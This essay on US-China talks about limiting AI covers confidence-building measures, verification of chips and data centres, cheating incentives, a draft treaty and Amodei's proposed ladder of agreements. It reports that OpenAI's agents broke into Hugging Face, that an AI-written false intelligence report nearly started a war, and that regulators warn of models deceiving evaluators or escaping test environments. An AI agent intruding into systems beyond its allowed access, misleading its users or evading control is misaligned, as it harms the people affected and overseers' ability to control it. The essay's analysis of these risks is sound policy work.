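In War on the Rocks (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan argues that the September agreement is a set of confidence-building measures and should be judged as such. It does not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. It achieves almost nothing by the standards of arms control, but the same would be true of a hotline, which is also a confidence-building measure.

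She argues for such measures because both countries have an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends. Some language models have tended towards nuclear options in simulated crises, and AI used to analyse intelligence can report a threat that does not exist. She says a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. An official who could telephone the other capital might find out that such a report was false.

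Lonergan thinks arms control for AI would be much harder, for several reasons:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect.
- Governments don't want to disclose what their systems can do.
- Nobody knows how large the military advantages of AI will be, so a government can't tell what it would be giving up.
- The technology changes quickly, which makes governments reluctant to accept any constraint.

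Some of these obstacles matter much less for a warning channel. A telephone line doesn't become obsolete when a new model comes out, and nobody has to separate civilian AI from military AI to use it. Secrecy is still a serious problem, because a government that reports an accident also reveals what its AI can do and where its safeguards failed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies were based in the United States. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have mistaken this for an attack by the American government. Washington could have used a channel to explain, but only if OpenAI had told it promptly, and Beijing would still have had to believe the explanation. An AI accident is also harder to define than a collision between ships, which the American and Soviet navies agreed to try to prevent in 1972.

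Lonergan also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself. This could happen with the AI talks, because the two governments have announced a dialogue or a next round at each stage since May but have not yet said what either must report.

### Why Washington is cautious

Trump wants the United States to stay ahead and sees international rules as a threat to that lead. In Shenzhen he said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good". A day later, at a press conference, he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. He also said there, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His opposition to regulation is compatible with the guardrails if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and not to a deal between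 two leaders.

Bessent sees no conflict between talking to China about AI and competing with it. He told CNBC that keeping people involved in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This view helps explain why Washington could accept a dialogue and a warning channel, since neither requires an American company to slow down.

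Some American officials distrust China as a negotiating partner. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington should have realistic expectations. The newspaper describes a worry that China will win easier terms by pleading that it is behind. American officials believe this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and again in talks on hacking under Obama. Their doubts about the 2015 hacking pledge have some basis.

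### Why Beijing is cautious

Chinese officials have reason to suspect limits proposed by the leading country, as Soviet leaders did with the Baruch Plan. Amodei's September essay proposed both a slowdown and measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China and stopping Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models. Asked about the essay on 14 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao interpreted the spokesman's reply as a response to Amodei's framing rather than a judgment on slowing down. New American restrictions on renting chips abroad, which took effect in November on the day Trump and Xi met, did little to ease China's suspicions.

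Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claim Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Chinese developers seem less confident. Remler says that Mythos impressed many of them "to the point of despair", and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power. So the suspicion that a limit would keep China behind seems better founded than the claim that China is winning. The effect of a limit would depend on its design. A rule that froze both countries where they are would preserve the American lead, whereas a common ceiling near today's best American models would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

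Beijing may also find the talks useful whatever they achieve. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says that Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay would suit a government that needs time to build its own chip industry, but it would also suit one that wanted a safety agreement and was waiting for better terms.

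China's domestic guidance suggests that its interest in safety is more than diplomatic. In Geneva its delegation treated loss of control as a theoretical problem, but in 2026 TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which identifies risks from models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee also asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September China's internet regulator called for vigilance over advanced models that escape companies' controlled test environments. These risks are similar to those that Amodei and OpenAI describe.

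Zhao points out that the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect these companies' training data and algorithms, and may require a security assessment before launch. But the rules do not require an independent evaluator inside a laboratory while it trains a model, and they may not cover a company that only publishes a model for others to download. China has recognised the dangers but does not yet require its companies to hold back because of them. The American position under the White House accord is roughly the same.

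The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that China is happy to keep talking to the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. China has more support there than in bilateral talks, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. Trump's hostility to global rules makes a UN agreement unlikely while he is president, so any limit that binds both countries will probably have to come from their own talks. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

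## Which conditions of past restraint hold for AI

The Miami summit may bring another statement about AI, but both countries would need more than goodwill to keep a limit. Past limits worked best when the parties could count what they were limiting and would notice cheating before it gave anyone an advantage. Limits also worked better when the leading party had a substitute or gained from the limit, when few parties had to agree, and when they believed they shared a danger. The table compares AI with four earlier cases on these conditions.

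| | Battleships (1922) | Biological weapons (1972) | CFCs (1987) | Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | AI (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Something to count** | Ships | Almost nothing | Production, and gas in the air | Missiles | Chips and data centres |
| **Cheating found in time** | Yes | No | Yes, because the harm was slow | Probably, while inspections lasted | Not with present tools |
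| **Gain or substitute for the leader** | Money saved | Nuclear weapons | New refrigerants | The Soviet Union destroyed more missiles | Uncertain |
| **Few parties** | Five navies | No | Few producers | Two countries | Two countries and a handful of companies |
| **Shared danger** | Weak | Partial | Strong after 1985 | Strong | Strong among developers, weaker among governments |
| **Outcome** | Lasted until 1936 | The Soviet Union cheated from the start | Still in force | Ended in 2019 | No limit yet |

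### What inspectors could count

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a study of why governments have limited some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They examined 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and asked two questions about each:

- How easily can an outsider tell military use from civilian use? A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.
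- How widely do armed forces and businesses use the technology? If it is everywhere, an inspector who checks one limit can learn a great deal about everything else.

Governments have often agreed to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart or when it was widely used, but almost never when both were true. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but nuclear technology is fairly isolated, so inspectors can look closely without learning much about the rest of a country's forces. Ships are widely used, but a navy can recognise a rival's warships from a distance. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and spacecraft since 1970 in the group with both problems. The only agreement they found in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They expect military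 AI to belong to the same group.

A technology can become easier or harder to limit as it develops. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft with the same boosters as its missiles and from the same sites. By 1971 its missiles were in silos and its space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could easily distinguish them. Vaynman and Volpe think this change and better satellites helped make SALT possible. Spacecraft became harder to limit, because one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, partly because Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

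A limit on all powerful AI would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a model was meant for military or civilian use. They would still need to know whether anyone was training a powerful model, and how easily they could find out depends on whether they look at chips, data centres, trained models or algorithms.

Chips are the easiest AI input to count. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. But counting them shows only what a country could train, and chips already sold are harder to trace than new ones.

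Data centres are also large and use a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. But The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to go inside, where the same machines may hold trade secrets or military work. METR's restricted access at Anthropic suggests that a host can limit what outsiders learn, but a government would find a rival's inspectors much harder to accept than evaluators it had chosen.

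A trained model is a file, so people can copy and hide it, and nobody can recall it once its maker has published it for download. Algorithms are even harder to control, since an improved training method may be a few lines of code or exist only in a researcher's memory. Inspectors can therefore check compliance with limits on AI mainly through hardware, much as DNA suppliers check orders.

### How soon cheating would have to come to light

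In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can last if d^k is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where k is the number of periods before the other side discovers cheating and responds. With a score of 5 for racing alone, rivals who weighted each period at 0.9 of the one before could tolerate a delay of six periods. AI may offer a much larger prize. Suppose racing alone brings 15 and costs the side that holds back 10, while the other scores stay at 3 and 1. The fraction becomes

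(15 − 3) / (15 − 1) = 12/14 ≈ 0.86.

Since 0.9 is above this and 0.9² = 0.81 is below it, the honest side now has to find the cheating within one period.

The victim's loss of 10 affects whether either side is willing to start, although it does not appear in the formula. Suppose each side would discover cheating after one period. If the other side keeps the bargain, holding back is worth 30 points in total and racing is worth 15 + 9 = 24. If the other side races from the beginning, holding back is worth −10 + 9 = −1 and racing is worth 10. Holding back therefore gains 6 points or loses 11, so it is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 65 percent likely to keep the bargain (11/17). With the original scores, it gained 16 or lost 1, so a 6 percent chance was enough. A bigger prize and a bigger loss make verification more urgent, but they also require much more trust from both sides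 before verification begins.

The technology suggests some deadlines, although the formula doesn't fix the length of a period. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped while China secretly continued at its present pace, China would catch up in about seven months. If inspectors found the cheating within three months, the United States would have about four months left to respond. If AI doubled the speed of Chinese research, the gap would close in three and a half months. China would have no such margin if the United States cheated, because it would fall further behind from the first day.

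A country that had to build a secret data centre would give the other side more time. By Finke's figures, the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one, using the output of a large power station, will take twelve. Satellites would have a good chance of noticing the work before training could start. A country that already has large data centres could instead switch chips from serving customers to training, which satellites cannot see. Verification would have to work inside existing buildings and within months.

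### What the leader could gain

DuPont had substitutes to sell, and the United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. AI companies have a partial substitute, because under a limit on new training they could keep selling their existing models and would save the cost of the next large training run. But investors have valued the leading companies expecting rapid growth, and many would probably see a lasting limit as a loss.

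The American government's position depends on what it thinks a more powerful AI could do. Under a limit on AI, the United States and China would both keep their nuclear weapons, so neither would be defenceless. If AI can't overcome nuclear retaliation, a country that holds back risks losing wealth and influence but probably not its survival. If AI can overcome it, giving up the lead alone could be catastrophic. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that an AI-enabled victory over a nuclear power would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. That gives Washington some reason to think it could tolerate a shared limit, though not much reason to want one.

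A limit could benefit the leading country by reducing the risk of a dangerous accident, or of an attack by a rival afraid of falling too far behind. Governments will value these benefits only if they believe the dangers are real. Saving money is a weaker incentive than it was for the naval powers in 1922, because governments paid for their battleships, while private investors pay for most AI and hope to profit from it.

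### How many parties would have to agree

In September, Alberto said that two American companies dominated progress in leading models. A few others in the United States and China are close enough to matter, so the number of parties is similar to that in the CFC business of the 1980s. The American and Chinese governments could bind nearly all of these companies by law, and the concentration of chipmaking would help them restrain everyone else.

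The number of parties may not stay small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China stopped advancing AI but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next country would reach their level in a couple of years. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, so projects that are too small to matter now could matter later.

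Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs, and offer countries that join access to data centres for permitted uses. The threat would be believable because members would control most of the supply. But the United States already bars sales of its best chips to China for other reasons, so China would gain little by joining unless the United States allowed some of those sales again.

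### Whether the rivals fear the same danger

The discovery of the ozone hole and the Cuban missile crisis each showed governments a danger that was hard to dismiss. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had some of that effect on the industry, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown soon afterwards. It did not have the same effect on the US government. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express.

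China's response was also hostile. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Smith (2026) concludes that people who want a slowdown still have to make China "properly scared". Chinese regulators have recognised several of the dangers that worry American companies, so the main problem may be that Beijing fears American dominance more than it fears those dangers.

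The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. In one version, both countries would like to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit a pause. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and a real chip shortage could still slow a laggard that wants to race. But the result supports sharing evidence of danger with China, including evidence that would embarrass an American company.

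The nuclear record suggests that fear leads to restraint only when rivals also feel a shared vulnerability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that major powers will reach an agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Washington and Beijing do not yet share one, since Washington wants to keep the lead that Beijing wants to end.

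### A treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe. In 2025 they drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through a joint council. It would limit AI in four ways:

1. **Training.** The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
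2. **Chips.** Members would find existing chips, track new ones and put every large group of them in a monitored building. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. **Research.** Members would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.
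4. **Enforcement.** Members would deny chips to countries outside the treaty and impose sanctions on violators. If those failed, they could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project.

The ban on training is strict enough that nobody could legally train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. The chip limit is also far lower than the threshold in the American export rule of November 2026, which is about 750 H100s. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so 16 of them at half speed would need about four years to reach the banned level but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. A small hidden group of chips could therefore break the monitoring rule easily, but not the ban.

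Inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the chips, because remote checks are still at an early stage. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop chips with tamper-resistant features that can show whether they are training a model or running one. These features would be designed to make a forbidden use look different from a permitted one, as silos did by accident for missiles.

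The limit on research is the most controversial part, but the rest would not last without it. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it falls a hundredfold in just over four years. A run of 10^22 calculations, which needs no approval, could then produce an ability that takes 10^24 today. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. They think verification is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so intelligence agencies could watch for violations and inspectors could interview researchers.

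Interviews will be less informative if AI does more of the research. The treaty's drafters warned that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, members would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. The drafters thought their 2025 treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. According to Amodei, AI was already speeding up its own development by September 2026, so a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive inspection than theirs.

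### How a treaty would end

Before joining an agreement to limit AI, governments would ask how they could leave it. Finke surveyed several past agreements, mostly on arms and the environment, and found that none included conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most only explained how an unhappy member could withdraw.

He judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by how well they track the danger, how easily governments can check them, how much freedom they leave to members and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to check but may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Members could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not accept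 its view of which dangers matter.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, for its members to agree on. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to study the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol required them to cut CFCs. Finke would impose the AI limit first because the technology changes much faster.

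A member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest data centre took about four months to build, so members would be free to respond by the time the new one opened. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, New START three months and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if every important country had joined.

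Four months' notice looks more dangerous if the country leaving is the United States or China. The other would have four months to prepare, which may be enough if it still has its chips and can restart training at the same time. But the departing country could secretly start early, so inspectors would have to stay until the notice expired. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more protection, but governments might then refuse to sign, or might leave without giving notice. The five-year term also has a weakness. If the limit on research failed, better algorithms would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 240 by the end of the term.

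### How a leader could make its promise believable

The United States might refuse to stop building powerful AI but promise never to use it to destroy another country's independence. Patell and Guest study whether rivals could believe that promise. They treat it as a way to protect the United States, because a government that expected to lose its sovereignty might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

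The main difficulty is that a promise made today has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A president who breaks a public promise may lose the trust of voters and allies, so other governments have some reason to believe the promise. In the original game, exploiting a partner brings 5 points and cooperating brings 3, so in a single round a selfish player will cooperate if the penalty for exploitation is more than 2. If exploitation brings 15, the penalty has to exceed 12. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation could hurt a dominant country that much, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival.

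Intentions can change as well. A later president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination looks possible. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make the forbidden act difficult or impossible, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, or using hardware that prevents AI from having certain abilities. Like an arms limit, these measures would require verification, because China would need to check that the United States had not kept an unrestricted copy of the AI.

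Reassuring China is easier if its leaders doubt that AI can bring total victory, that the United States will achieve it first, or that the United States would use such power against them. A promise then only has to reduce their fear enough to make an attack look like the worse choice. It also only has to last until China catches up. Patell and Guest's approach is most useful as a supplement to a limit, since a rival that expects decent treatment from the leader has less reason to race. On its own, it would require China to rely on American goodwill, as the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to do.

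Promises by the American government may not reassure China if companies build the AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise would therefore have to cover what the government could obtain from companies.

### Amodei's ladder

In his September essay, Amodei proposed four increasingly ambitious levels of agreement with China. The New Indian Express describes the lowest as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, and the highest is a full pause.

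A ban on biological weapons made with AI would be the easiest to sign, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such weapons however they are made. It would require little new restraint from governments, though it could lead them to demand better safeguards from companies. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies that are hard to inspect, limiting what people do with them instead of what they possess. But other countries may then learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

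A speed limit would require much more. SALT worked because satellites could count missile launchers, but nobody outside a company can measure how fast its AI is improving. Amodei concedes that companies could get around limits on the resources they use, and The New Indian Express objects that his plan needs "a speedometer nobody has built". A compulsory wait between models might be easier to check than a rate of improvement, because an evaluator inside a company could see when training began. The United States and China would then each have to admit evaluators that the other trusted.

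TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei called an agreement among governments on a global pause unlikely. In November he went further and described pausing as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Starting with modest agreements and moving to more demanding ones resembles how the superpowers moved from a hotline to SALT and then to inspections. But the early agreements would make the later ones easier only if they also developed ways to verify the later ones. A ban on weapons that both countries already reject could last for years without an inspector ever entering a data centre.

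### Objections and replies

Some critics reject the comparison with past technologies altogether. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the common objections: AI is useful throughout the economy, private companies build it, outsiders can hardly detect it, and experts disagree about its dangers. She replies that even a dissimilar precedent can be useful, because we also learn from seeing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her reply is a good reason to compare conditions, but it gives only weak support for copying institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

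Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the narrower objection that scientific rivals may hold back, as they did at Asilomar, but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The objection is strong against voluntary promises, and several AI companies have already weakened theirs because of competition. It is weaker against a rule that covers every competitor, and DuPont came to prefer such a rule to one that covered only American companies.

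Many Americans expect that China would cheat on an AI agreement. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that Beijing might not join at all, and that its interest in safeguards has mostly been a way to reduce the American lead. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they would let each use its own intelligence agencies as well as shared inspections. The Soviet record supports this caution, since satellites exposed the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk but nobody could inspect the biological weapons programme. These checks fail if China can hide enough chips to train a dangerous model, and nobody yet knows how many chips that would take.

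A June 2026 Anthropic report, which Goldstein quotes, warns that earlier verification systems took decades to build and that "We don't have that long". It also says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. But much of the past delay was political, and the INF Treaty's negotiators settled inspection terms in under two years once both governments wanted an agreement. Anthropic had evaluators at work about a month after promising to admit them. However, engineers still have to invent some of the tools for checking chips, and political will can't guarantee that they succeed in time. Governments could begin with measures that need no new tools, such as registering chips and large data centres.

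Another worry is that inspecting data centres and monitoring researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This comparison depends on superintelligence being near. If it is not, the danger from the new powers would be harder to justify.

A delay would also lead to deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage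 points. A twenty-year halt would have to lower it by nearly 4 points.

These figures leave out future generations and everything else that AI might improve or damage, but they show why the length of a delay matters. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent could easily support waiting a year or two, as long as researchers used the time well. Amodei thinks they now could, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show how AI goes wrong. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades, so justifying it would take either a much greater danger or much stronger evidence that waiting would reduce the danger. Their proposal would keep current models and narrow medical tools available, which would prevent some of the deaths that a complete halt would cause.
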